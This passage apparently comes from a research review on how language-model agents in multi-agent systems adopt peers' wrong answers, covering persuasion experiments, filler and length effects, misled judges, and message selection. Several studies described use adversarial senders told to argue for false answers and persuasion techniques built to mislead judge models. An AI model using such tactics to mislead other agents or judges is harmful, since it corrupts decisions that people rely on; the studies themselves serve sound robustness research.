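They first tested this prompt on cases in which the agent was right and had kept its answer on the re-ask. From these 1,466 agent-question pairs, they chose the 294 most at risk of harm according to a statistical model. Harmful adoption fell from 52.7% to 39.1%. But persuading these agents to keep their answers was almost certain to help because all of them were right, and in practice a builder doesn't know which agents are right.

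When the researchers instead targeted the fifth of all 5,200 pairs that were most likely to switch, only 19.4% of the agents had started with the right answer. The prompt reduced adoption of peers' answers by 9.0 points, of which 6.9 were adoptions that didn't improve accuracy and 2.1 were corrections. Many of the 6.9 points probably came from agents that would have exchanged one wrong answer for another, and preventing those switches doesn't change accuracy. Accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points.

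The statistical model was much better at predicting whether an agent would adopt a peer's answer than whether an agent with the right answer would adopt a wrong one. It relied mainly on how many peers agreed with the agent and how many supported another answer. Given one agent that would adopt a peer's answer and one that wouldn't, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. It succeeded only 66% of the time at identifying agents that would switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The agents' stated confidence helped little, averaging 99.5 out of 100 for right answers and 97.2 for wrong ones.

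Hussain and Nielbo tested a very similar instruction on their 23 models, telling them to change an answer only if they could identify a specific reason. On MMLU, the models kept 4.9 percentage points more of their right answers but accepted 10.7 points fewer corrections. The instruction therefore improves accuracy only if the questions where peers could mislead a model outnumber those where they could correct it by more than about 2.2 to 1. Qu and colleagues had models reflect once more after seeing their peers' responses, which cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 41.2% and beneficial ones from 52.7% to 33.4%. Reflecting mostly made models return to their first answer, whether or not it was right.

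A receiver that can't work out a question has little basis for distinguishing a peer's right answer from a wrong one. An instruction to resist can make it change its answer less often, but doesn't help it identify which changes to make. Working through the problem can help, because it gives the receiver evidence that doesn't come from its peers. This is probably why reasoning first helped Hussain and Nielbo's models keep right answers (by 7.2 points) and accept corrections (by 9.6 points) on subjects where they could derive the answer.

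In the clinical study, prompting agents to critically review their peers cut adoption of the peers' answers from 64% to 12%. The peers in that comparison were always wrong, so it doesn't show how many corrections the same prompt would block. The researchers also built a referee that asks an agent the question again in private, and flags the agent's committee answer if it matches the peers' answer but the private one doesn't. This detects peer influence, which can be good. In a check on exam questions where both peers were right, the referee flagged 7 of 65 cases. In all 7, the agent was right after reading its peers and wrong in private, so restoring its private answer would have undone a correction.

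Hao, Hussain and Qu and their respective colleagues all tested their instructions with peers that gave only answers. The same instructions might work less well when agents share full reasoning. An agent that changes its answer only for a concrete reason would get none from the bare answer "29 days", but a peer's rationale about leap years would give it one, even though the rule is false.

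## Whether the argument persuades, or its length and repetition

Adding a rationale to a wrong answer makes the message longer and usually repeats the answer. A receiver that switches to "29 days" after reading a paragraph about leap years may have accepted the paragraph's false rule. Or it may have switched because the message was long and mentioned 29 twice, in which case a nonsense paragraph that was as long and repetitive would have had the same effect.

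Builders need to know whether receivers are persuaded by the argument itself or by its length and repetition, because this affects whether a short rationale is safe to share. If the argument persuades them, withholding reasoning works because they never read it, and a one-sentence rationale could do nearly as much damage as a page. If length and repetition persuade them, withholding reasoning works only because it shortens the message, so a short rationale might be safe and would still give receivers something to check.

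### Adding the sender's thinking to its argument

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, where they had pairs of models try to persuade each other. They used seven models: o4-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, Hunyuan-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Three of these (Gemini, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan) can run with thinking on or off, which made ten versions in total.

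The questions came from MMLU. The researchers moved every right answer to option A and told the sender to assume that option D was completely true and persuade others of it. The receiver had to reply with a single letter. They counted only questions that the receiver had got right alone, so every successful persuasion replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Every message contained a written argument, so no receiver saw only a conclusion. The researchers varied whether the message also included the thinking text the sender had produced first. Including it raised harmful adoption by 21 percentage points on average.

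Thinking had this effect only when the receiver could read it. When senders thought first but didn't share their thinking, Gemini was 8.7 points less persuasive than when it didn't think, Qwen3-32B was 2.4 points less persuasive, and Hunyuan was 1.7 points more persuasive. So thinking didn't generally help senders write better arguments. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may have introduced conflicting material into the arguments.

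Turning on the receivers' own thinking cut harmful adoption by 3.4 points when the sender's thinking was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was visible.

### Replacing the thinking with filler

To find out what in the sender's thinking persuaded receivers, the researchers replaced the thinking with other text and kept the sender's written argument. They did this with only one pair of small models, Hunyuan-7B as the sender and Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver.

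| Text in place of the thinking | Harmful adoption |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's real thinking | 65.8% |
| Padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Gemini's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

The padding was a meaningless symbol that developers normally use to bring short inputs up to a standard length. It matched the length of the real thinking on each question, which isolates the effect of length, and it added 16.0 points, compared with 19.5 for the real thinking. Random tokens of the same total length did almost as well, so the result is less likely to depend on some quirk of the padding symbol. Repeating the conclusion to that length gave the receiver no additional reasons, yet it added 5.1 points more than the real thinking did.

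At equal length, the real thinking beat padding by only 3.5 points, but the reasoning in it could have had two larger effects that partly cancelled out. A model that has to defend a falsehood may well write down both reasons for it and doubts about it, which would push the receiver in opposite directions.

The result with Gemini's thinking is the hardest to explain by length alone. Gemini's text may have been much shorter than Hunyuan's, but adding it still made the message longer, and harmful adoption fell by 13.9 points from the 46.3% seen with no thinking. If only length mattered, adding text could not have lowered the rate.

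Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to flawed or contradictory reasoning. A more encouraging possibility is that the thinking from Gemini, a much stronger model than Hunyuan, may have contained facts that show the answer to be wrong, and the receiver used them. Under either explanation, the receiver responded to the content of the text.

One of their examples also suggests that content matters, because the receiver took from the sender's argument a new reading of the question, which padding couldn't have given it. The question was which animal's influenza viruses have caused most pandemics. The sender argued for humans, on the grounds that a virus has to adapt to humans before it can cause a pandemic. The receiver, which was thinking before it answered, reasoned that what counted was adaptation to humans and "not just where it originated", and it chose humans.

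### One more sentence

In the revised version, the researchers also added fixed amounts of each kind of filler. The table shows harmful adoption for the same pair of models.

| Filler | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padding | 47.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 62.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

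More filler of any kind led to more harmful adoption. But 20 tokens of the conclusion, about one sentence, had as much effect as padding that matched the length of the real thinking, which averaged 362 tokens (about 260 words).

The researchers then fixed the total length at 362 tokens and varied how many times the conclusion appeared and where. When the conclusion appeared once and padding filled the rest, harmful adoption was 73.2% to 73.8%, depending on the position. When it appeared ten times, harmful adoption was 72.6% to 74.1%. Nearly all of the effect came from restating the conclusion once, although Zhao and colleagues describe repetition as a cause of persuasion.

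For this receiver, restating the answer and adding a lot of text each raised harmful adoption by about 16 points, and doing both raised it by about 27. The effect of restating the answer resembles that of the unattributed answers in Hu and Qu's experiment.

### Persuasion or confusion

Padding might confuse the receiver instead of persuading it. Hundreds of meaningless symbols could make the question harder to process, so the receiver may default to the answer named in the message. Hu and Qu's neutral reminders, which named no answer, also made small models' answers less stable. No variant in the substitution test adds padding to a question without an argument, so the test can't separate confusion from persuasion.

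This is harder to settle because the right answer was always A and the sender's answer was always D. If Qwen2.5-7B tends to choose D when its input is confusing, padding would raise the measured rate even if the receiver ignored the sender. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When they swapped the two positions, the differences between models stayed much the same but the rates changed. This check supports the 21-point average more than it supports the padding result.

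The single-letter reply also matters, because a receiver that can't write anything before it answers has little chance to work through an argument and so probably relies more on superficial cues.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at Qwen2.5-7B's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. In the final layer, each token in the sender's conclusion received 0.63% of the attention on average, and each token in the explanation received 0.03%. They infer that the model relies on confident conclusions and overlooks the reasoning. But these figures are per token, so an explanation 21 times as long as the conclusion would receive the same total attention.

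When the researchers masked the key words of the conclusion but left the reasoning visible, a receiver that had switched answers no longer did so. They warn that attention isn't evidence of causation and that masking can remove the words that identify the answer. The second warning greatly weakens the result, since a receiver can hardly adopt an answer if it can't see which one the sender recommends.

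If meaningless filler can influence a receiver this much, other experiments can't treat it as a neutral way to equalise message length. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) uses filler to bring its main prompts to a similar length, so adding a rationale also changes the amount of filler, and comparisons between prompts don't isolate the rationale's effect. The study therefore includes a second set of prompts without filler, but these differ in length.

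### Rationales for a different problem

Bertalanič and Fortuna (May 2026) used coherent filler unrelated to the question. Teams of ten copies of a small model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each agent read shortened rationales and answers from its nine peers. In the second condition, it read rationales that peers had written for unrelated problems. In the third, it saw only its own previous answer.

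The arithmetic questions used large, awkward numbers, and the academic ones came from five hard subjects, including college physics and formal logic. The table shows how often the team's final vote was right.

| Model and questions | Own answer only | Irrelevant rationales | Relevant rationales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
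| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, academic | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

In five of the six rows, teams did worse with relevant rationales than with irrelevant ones. The exception is Llama on academic questions, where teams did 1.3 points better with relevant rationales. The first row is the most reliable because it covers 1,017 problems, while the others cover 100 each. Every row had three runs. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that relevant rationales had no measurable benefit over irrelevant ones.

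That is true of the votes, but individual agents sometimes benefited. On arithmetic, Llama agents were right 36.9% of the time after relevant rationales, 26.2% after irrelevant ones and 32.2% after seeing only their own answer. The team's vote was about equally accurate in all three conditions. As in the debate among GPT-4o agents, many of the individual gains probably came from agents joining a majority that was already right.

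Agents agreed with their peers far more often when the rationales were relevant. On arithmetic, 73.4% of Qwen agents ended up with their peers' most common answer when the rationales were relevant, compared with 1.3% when the rationales came from other problems. On the academic questions, agents that read irrelevant rationales matched the most common answer about a quarter of the time, the rate expected by chance with four options. With relevant rationales, the figure was 70% to 86%, depending on the model. (These shares appear to include agents that already agreed with the majority.) Extra text can't convey an answer by itself. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the padding came with an argument for a particular wrong answer, so the length may have strengthened a claim already in the message.

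Irrelevant text could still do a lot of harm. On arithmetic, Ministral teams scored 17.0 points lower after reading irrelevant rationales than when they saw only their own answer, and 27.6 points lower after reading relevant ones. If irrelevant text fairly represents the effect of length alone, more than half of the harm from peers' rationales in that case came from having more to read. Qwen teams, however, did slightly better at arithmetic after reading irrelevant rationales.

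Irrelevant text is an imperfect control for length. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that their irrelevant rationales were coherent solutions to other problems, so agents may have picked up useful arithmetic steps or formatting from them. They recommend random or shuffled text for a stricter test. Prompt lengths also differed. Qwen teams read about 15,800 tokens per arithmetic problem in debate and about 11,100 with irrelevant rationales, so some of the extra harm in debate could come from length.

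The researchers also repeated the arithmetic test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Its teams were right 58.6% of the time with relevant rationales, 59.0% with irrelevant ones and 63.0% with neither. The researchers tested one model that reasons at length before answering, Qwen3-8B, but without the irrelevant-rationale condition. On 100 academic questions, it scored 90% after debate and 87% after reconsidering alone, so peers' rationales may be more useful to such models.

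### Longer arguments and short ones

Padding isolates the effect of length, but real agents that write more usually give more reasons too. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested this more common case. One agent read the answers and rationales of five peers and made the final decision. Four of the peers answered honestly in one sentence. The fifth was an opponent instructed to defend a particular wrong answer, and its rationale grew in steps from one sentence (about 30–60 words) to three paragraphs (about 120–290 words).

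All the agents in this test ran on Qwen2.5, with either 7 or 14 billion parameters. Length made the biggest difference on questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, whose passages contained enough evidence to settle the answer. The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy on these questions. Its last column comes from a separate test in which two of the five peers were opponents.

| Model and topic | No opponent | One, one sentence | One, three paragraphs | Two, one sentence each |
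| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, gender | 82.3% | 77.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 7B, race | 90.7% | 85.8% | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| 14B, gender | 83.4% | 81.4% | 71.9% | 65.1% |
| 14B, race | 94.2% | 91.4% | 81.2% | 73.4% |

Ko and colleagues suggest that one opponent making a long argument can be as disruptive as a larger group of opponents. For the 7B model, lengthening the argument did about as much harm as adding a second opponent, but for the 14B model, adding a second opponent did considerably more.

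In the same table, a one-sentence rationale from one opponent lowered the 7B model's score by about 5 points, and extending it to three paragraphs lowered the score by only about 3 more. For the 14B model, the sentence lowered the score by 2 to 3 points and the extra length by about 10. Limiting length would therefore have protected the stronger model quite well and the weaker one much less. These losses include the effects of the wrong answer itself and of having one fewer honest peer.

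Length mattered little elsewhere. Lengthening the argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.7 points on academic questions and on questions about using software tools. Some of those differences come from only a few questions. When the BBQ passage didn't settle the answer, making "unknown" correct, the 14B model hardly changed and the 7B model lost about 4 points.

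In one case, a passage described a man who had just started counselling at a crisis centre, and a woman there who was an experienced therapist and "was able to help". The question was who provides counselling. Several peers correctly answered that the woman does, each in one sentence. The opponent argued in five sentences that the passage didn't give enough information, and the deciding agent agreed, reusing the opponent's wording. The deciding agent seems to have adopted the opponent's argument as well as its answer, though an agent's account of its decision is weak evidence of what caused that decision.

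The style of an argument can matter even when its length barely changes. Ko and colleagues had three of the five peers defend the wrong answer with appeals to their own expertise, to logic and evidence, or to emotion, which changed the length of their rationales by only about five words. The 7B model did no worse than with neutral rationales, and sometimes did better. The 14B model lost accuracy on academic questions when opponents appealed to expertise or logic. All three styles lowered its accuracy on BBQ questions without enough evidence, by up to 7 points, but none did on those with enough evidence. The 14B model's weaknesses were almost the reverse of those in the length test, so the effects of length and rhetoric probably don't come from one general weakness for impressive-looking text.

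Other results count against length as the main explanation. Hao and colleagues found that generic text made one of the three models they tested less likely to adopt a wrong answer. Kim and Khashabi found that a concise statement of where two answers diverge persuaded models more often than full reasoning with half its sentences removed, and that a blunt challenge of a few words persuaded them most often.

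Short messages can therefore spread errors too, especially when they are assertive or make a specific point. Shortening also has a drawback if the sender's reasoning contains doubts or contrary facts, because those may be cut first. Gemini's thinking made the receiver less likely to adopt the wrong answer, and a strict word limit could have removed whatever caused this.

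## Whether receivers can tell sound steps from unsound ones

The doubts and mistakes in a sender's reasoning protect a receiver only if the receiver understands what they imply. A receiver that can tell sound steps from unsound ones can gain from a peer's reasoning even when the peer is wrong, but one that can't will treat a longer rationale as just more reason to agree. The earlier inequality represents this ability as d, the chance that a receiver notices a flaw and rejects the answer.

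Judging tasks come closer to measuring d than debates and handoffs do, because a judge has no earlier answer of its own to keep and only has to decide whether someone else's answer is right.

### Judges that could answer the questions themselves

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that read images as well as text. Six were commercial, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and eight were open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each model saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers kept the answer fixed and changed only the explanation that came with it.

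For each of 70 easy questions, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a plausible wrong answer with supporting reasoning, then rewrote that reasoning using each of 41 persuasion techniques. When the judges answered the questions themselves, they were right 93.2% of the time on average. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers presented without an explanation and 77% of those presented with a persuasive one.

Even without an explanation, the judges accepted about 16% of the wrong answers, more than twice their own error rate. A model that can solve a problem won't necessarily use that ability to check someone else's answer. The table shows how much the judges varied.

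| Judge | Own accuracy | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | Wrong answers rejected, persuasive explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 92% | 74% | 57% |

Eleven of the 14 judges rejected fewer wrong answers when they read explanations. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna. All the commercial judges ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so they might have done better at a higher one.

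### A lower bar for right and wrong answers

The easy set contained only wrong answers, so a judge's results would look the same whether it had become less discerning or more lenient about everything. The main set can separate these because it has both right and wrong answers. GPT-5.4 mini had answered its 180 harder questions in the ordinary way, getting 84 right and 96 wrong.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
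| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Relevant explanations made judges accept more wrong answers and more right ones. Cai and colleagues separated leniency from discernment with signal detection theory, which measures discernment as

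d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. (This d′ is unrelated to the d in the inequality.) A judge that rejects right and wrong answers equally often scores zero. On the average rates in the table, d′ is about 0.54 with no explanation and 0.61 with a plain justification. Calculated judge by judge, the average changes were between 0.04 and 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Explanations lowered the bar for acceptance and left the judges about as discerning as before.

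We can calculate d′ the same way from adoption rates, treating beneficial adoption as accepting right answers and harmful adoption as accepting wrong ones. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, d′ was 0.50 when models saw only a different answer and 0.54 when they saw full reasoning. In the GPT-4o debate, the adjusted rates give 0.26 with answers only and 0.22 with reasoning. These scores are rough because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder than the ones it gets right. Still, in all three experiments, reasoning made receivers much more willing to accept an answer, but not noticeably better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

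The judges evidently noticed whether an explanation fitted the question and the answer. Generic text hardly affected them, and reasoning copied from a different question made them reject far more answers, including over half of the right ones. They were much worse at noticing whether an explanation was true. Judges had called some wrong answers "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation. They accepted 36–39% of these when a plausible explanation was added, and 10% when generic text was added.

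Pointing to the evidence didn't help judges catch wrong answers either. In a separate test, 12 of the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came alone, 57.5% of those that came with a plain justification, and 50.3% when a red box also marked the object that the answer named. The box seems to have worked as further support for the answer, even though it should make a claim easier to check.

Older text models did something similar with questions about everyday life. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), 17 models rated the plausibility of right and wrong answers from 1 to 5, with and without arguments written by GPT-4o. On one set of questions, an argument for an answer raised eight OpenAI models' ratings by 1.03 points when the answer was wrong and by 0.25 when it was right. Right answers started at 4.30, so they had less room to rise. But with one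 argument for and one against, the gap between right and wrong answers also shrank, from 2.06 points to 1.27. Human raters' gap shrank too, from 1.94 to 1.46.

The answers to those questions can't be strictly proved, and a clever argument can make almost any everyday claim sound possible. Receivers should have a better chance of telling sound steps from unsound ones in problems where the steps can be checked.

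### Stronger and weaker debaters

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* used logic puzzles in which every step can be checked. Each player is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Agents, usually three, first assigned roles to all the players. They then discussed the players one at a time and could revise each role after hearing the arguments. For example, if the agents agree that two players are knights, a third player who says that exactly one of them is telling the truth can't be a knight, because both are.

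With debate, individual agents' accuracy rose from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four players, and from 22.7% to 44.9% on puzzles with eight. The study had no condition in which agents spent as long reconsidering alone, so their peers' arguments may explain only part of the gain.

The gains also depended heavily on the model. When an agent began a discussion with the same wrong view of a player as the majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right view 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its teams. Some of these agents may never have received a sound argument for the right view, since the whole team could have been wrong.

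The researchers had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of the arguments. Agents that followed highly rated arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while those that didn't were generally right less than 55% of the time. This comparison is partly circular, because a rater that can solve the puzzle will tend to rate arguments for the right answer highly, so following those arguments nearly amounts to being right.

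The study's other evidence comes from eight-player puzzles. When GPT-5 mini gave a highly rated argument, its teammates were right 80% of the time, compared with 93% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini gave one. Because a strong model's teammates are mostly weaker than it is, the researchers infer that weak models can't judge the quality of an argument. They may well be right, but there is another possible explanation for the difference. A weak model probably produces sound arguments mainly at the easy points of a puzzle, where its teammates would have done well anyway.

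### Reasoning before answering

If receivers judge other agents' steps poorly, they may do better by working through the problem themselves. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, reasoning first cut the rate at which models adopted their peers' wrong answer from 13.3% to 6.7%.

The peers gave no reasons, so the models had no steps to judge as sound or unsound. The models' own reasoning gave them something else to rely on and reduced the effect of the peers' group labels. Without reasoning, the models adopted the wrong answer 16.7% of the time when the peers shared their group label and 7.6% when the peers had a different one, averaged over three kinds of label. With reasoning, the rates were 8.1% and 5.6%, and neither differed significantly from the rate without labels.

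Oddly, models that answered at once were more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer when one peer from another group gave the right one. They did so 21.4% of the time. Reasoning also removed this effect, and the rate fell to 8.0%.

Reasoning protected receivers much less in the handoffs that Gong and colleagues studied. It made little difference to most models when the sender's mistakes were natural, and receivers often quoted the right evidence but still followed the peer. The tasks may explain the contrast. A model can compare two lines or solve a logic problem without using anything its peers said. In the handoffs, the passages were sometimes ambiguous, and the draft already favoured one reading.

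The judging experiments also suggest limits on how well receivers can detect unsound reasoning. When Cai and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers by at least 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main test. In another test, ten judges rejected 13% more wrong answers when told to determine their own answer before checking the proposed one than when they read explanations without that instruction. Telling them to be conservative increased rejections of wrong answers by 25%, though the effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B to a loss of 1.0 for InternVL3.5-8B. These judges had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write out their own solution, which would probably provide most of the benefit.

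A builder could also have the receiver write down its own answer before it sees the message. The receiver could then compare its answer with the sender's, but the comparison wouldn't show which was right if they differed. In the handoff experiments, wrong messages still led receivers to abandon correct answers they had already worked out.

### The value of a message with a wrong answer

The best a receiver can do with a bare wrong answer is ignore it, but a rationale can contain a useful step even if the sender reached the wrong conclusion. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, measured how often receivers benefit from such rationales.

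They define the value of a message as the change in the receiver's chance of success when it is included:

value = P(right with all the messages) − P(right with all the messages except this one).

A positive value means the message helps this receiver, given the other messages it reads. The same message could have a different value if those other messages were different.

In their system, five agents attempt the same problem from different angles, without seeing one another's work. Each writes a short structured message with its answer first, then its approach, key idea, the assumption it depends on most, something to check, and its confidence. A receiver reads all five messages and solves the problem, with instructions to verify the reasoning and a warning that some answers may be wrong. The researchers ran this on 1,000 problems from five science and mathematics benchmarks with Gemma 4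 31B and again with gpt-oss-120b, using the same model for all agents in each run.

One of the problems concerns cold rolling, in which two rollers squeeze a metal slab to make it thinner. The slab is 250 mm thick, the rollers are 450 mm in diameter, and they grip the slab at an angle of 10°. The task is to find the maximum thickness a single pass can remove. The answer key accepts anything from 6.60 to 7.40 mm.

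All five agents got the greatest reduction wrong, answering 1.73, 3.45, 11.03, 17.45 and 39.67 mm. But the agent that answered 1.73 also gave a formula for it, the roller's radius times the square of the tangent of the angle. With a radius of 225 mm and tan 10° ≈ 0.1763, the formula gives 225 × 0.1763² ≈ 7.00 mm, which is right. The agent that answered 39.67 had multiplied the radius by the tangent without squaring it.

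| Messages the receiver read | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| All five | 13 of 40 |
| All except the one that answered 1.73 | 0 of 20 |
| All except the one that answered 39.67 | 19 of 20 |

The message with the formula therefore has a value of 13/40 − 0/20, or +0.325, and the message that answered 39.67 has a value of 13/40 − 19/20, or −0.625. If the agents had shared only their conclusions, the receiver would have seen five wrong numbers and no formula. Sharing the reasoning made it possible for the receiver to reach the right answer, but it also introduced a false step that the receiver usually followed instead.

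Yang and colleagues chose this case because it shows both effects, and no other case met their criteria. Removing a whole message also doesn't prove that the formula was what helped, although the receiver's right answers in the original runs were all 7.00.

### Whether the benefit is real

The researchers saved the messages and replayed the receiver's step to separate a message's effect from random variation. They ran five replays per problem, each with two runs that included all five messages and five runs that each left out a different one. Even at the least random setting, the two runs with all five messages differed in correctness in 2.1% of Gemma's replays and 7.3% of gpt-oss's.

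For Gemma, 73 messages with wrong answers appeared to help consistently. Some of these results were surely due to chance, so the researchers retested each message with 20 fresh replays, and 34 passed. Using messages that had shown no effect as controls, they estimated that chance alone would produce at most 11 to 21 passes on average, depending on how they scored the controls. Some of the 34 are therefore probably flukes, but not all. The benefits also shrank in the retest, to about a third of their original size on average.

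Two of the researchers checked the answers in a sample of the helpful messages, without knowing how the messages had been classified. They agreed that 22 of the 25 answers were wrong and disagreed about the other three, so mistaken grading doesn't explain the result.

Length doesn't explain most of the benefit either. In another round of fresh runs, messages with wrong answers that had originally helped raised the receiver's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points compared with leaving them out, and by 20.0 points compared with replacing them with neutral text of the same word count. Having text there therefore accounts for only about 5.5 points of the benefit. Something in the content helped, although the experiment doesn't show which part.

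Other messages with wrong answers, which had originally lowered accuracy, lowered it again, by 12.3 points compared with leaving them out and by 8.3 points compared with neutral text, though the second difference was just short of statistical significance. The helpful and harmful effects nearly cancelled out, so including a message with a wrong answer raised Gemma's chance of success by 0.43 points on average. Gemma did no better with all five messages than when it solved the problems alone with a different prompt.

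### Limits by model and benchmark

Almost all the evidence that wrong messages can be useful comes from Gemma. For gpt-oss-120b, messages that looked helpful in the first replays had no effect in later ones, while messages that looked harmful still lowered its chance of success by 7.9 points. On average, a wrong message lowered that chance by 1.66 points.

Pass rates also varied by benchmark. Of Gemma's 73 candidates, 42 came from Omni-MATH-2, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 8 of those passed the fresh test. Of the other 31, 26 passed. The researchers had switched to a different server for the Omni-MATH-2 runs, so they can't tell whether the problems or the server caused the lower pass rate. Without the SciBench problems, 19 candidates passed, fewer than the 22.7 that chance might produce under the strictest assumptions.

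The message format probably made wrong answers with good reasoning more common. Agents had to answer before giving their reasoning, and the reasoning was sometimes better than the answer, as with the rolling formula. The researchers later had Gemma agents write messages in both orders, on problems that Gemma could solve alone. In four of the five benchmarks, 52.0% of answers were wrong when the answer came first and 32.5% were wrong when the reasoning came first. An automated check found that 9.6% of the wrong messages in answer-first order contained reasoning that reached the right answer, compared with 1.7% in reasoning-first order. Agents that reason before answering, as current models commonly do, may therefore produce fewer wrong answers accompanied by good reasoning.

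Wrong messages that contain useful reasoning matter most when no agent has the right answer. The researchers compared a rule that used each message's measured value with one that used only whether its answer was right. When a problem had both right and wrong messages, the two rules did equally well in 256 of 262 cases. About 89% of the advantage from using the measured values came from the 367 problems on which all five answers were wrong. This qualifies the earlier point that about half of the agents with persistent wrong answers in the GPT-4o debate had no peer to copy the right one from. A bare answer could hardly have helped those agents, but a sound step in a wrong rationale might have.

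### Picking out the useful messages

A receiver that could tell helpful messages from harmful ones could keep the benefit and avoid the harm. Gemma doesn't seem to have told them apart. It was 12.4 points more likely to use a distinctive number or intermediate result when a helpful wrong message contained it, and 12.5 points more likely when a harmful one did. This measure is incomplete, because the researchers could trace such results in only about a third of the wrong messages, and a receiver can also use an idea without repeating a number.

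A separate model did no better. Yang and colleagues compared several ways to choose which of the five messages to remove by measuring how much each improved accuracy over random removal.

| How the removed message was chosen | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier replays, scored with the answer key | 2.56 |
| Knowledge of which answers were right | 0.93 |
| Trained ranking model | 0.15 |
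| Message length | 0.11 |
| Sender's stated confidence | 0.06 |
| A model that read the messages and judged them | 0.04 |

Only the methods that used the answer key had a clear effect. The 2.56-point gain shows that some messages were worth removing, but the judging model was barely better than chance at picking them. It had no training for the task. Models trained to check each step of a solution might do better, but they weren't tested.

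In *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) had more success by examining the receiver's internals in three small models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Messages again had mixed effects. For Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages corrected the receiver's answer and 1.2% made a right answer wrong, while Gemma became less accurate on average.

As a model reads, it produces internal values called activations. The researchers recorded how a message changed some of the receiver's activations, then ran the receiver without the message and inserted the recorded values. On a set of questions that required combining facts from several passages, inserting these values reproduced over 96% of the answer changes that messages had caused in Gemma and Qwen3-4B. Values from a different message reproduced only 41% of the changes in Gemma and 55% in Qwen3-4B. A message's effect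 on the answer could therefore largely be detected in the receiver's activations before it wrote anything.

The researchers used this to build a selector. The receiver reads each possible combination of messages, including none. A simple scoring formula then uses the text and the activations of the receiver and senders to predict which combination will give the best answer. The researchers trained the formula on 340 questions with known answers. When the models had to choose between two possible answers, using the selected messages was 4.4 to 7.2 percentage points more accurate than always using both available messages.

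That comparison is more informative than the study's larger reported gains over other multi-agent systems. In one set of tests, the study's agents sent source passages with their responses, while the competing systems sent only responses. In another, where the study's system led by up to 30.7 points, the researchers limited each competitor to the amount of text their own system had generated.

Without the selector, the receivers read both messages and did worse, so the selector's success doesn't mean that they could judge the messages themselves. The activations contained at least some of the information needed to choose better, but extracting it took training on known answers. The method also needs access to those activations, so it works with open-weight models but not with agents that a builder can reach only through a company's service. And because the receiver must first read every combination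 of messages, the number of readings doubles with each additional message, from 4 with two messages to 32 with five.

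## Whether a false premise outlives the conclusion it supported

A receiver may reject a message's answer, perhaps because it has worked out a different one, even if it can't find the false step in the reasoning. It may then keep the false step and rely on it in a later task, as in the leap-year example.

Suppose one agent tells another that a customer's laptop warranty started on 10 March 2024 and lasts one year, so it doesn't cover a fault reported on 1 June 2025. The receiver knows that the warranty lasts two years and correctly answers that it does cover the fault. But it doesn't notice that the start date is also wrong and should be 10 May 2024. The error makes no difference until the customer reports another fault on 20 April 2026. The warranty still has almost three weeks to run, but the receiver calculates that it ended in March and refuses the claim.

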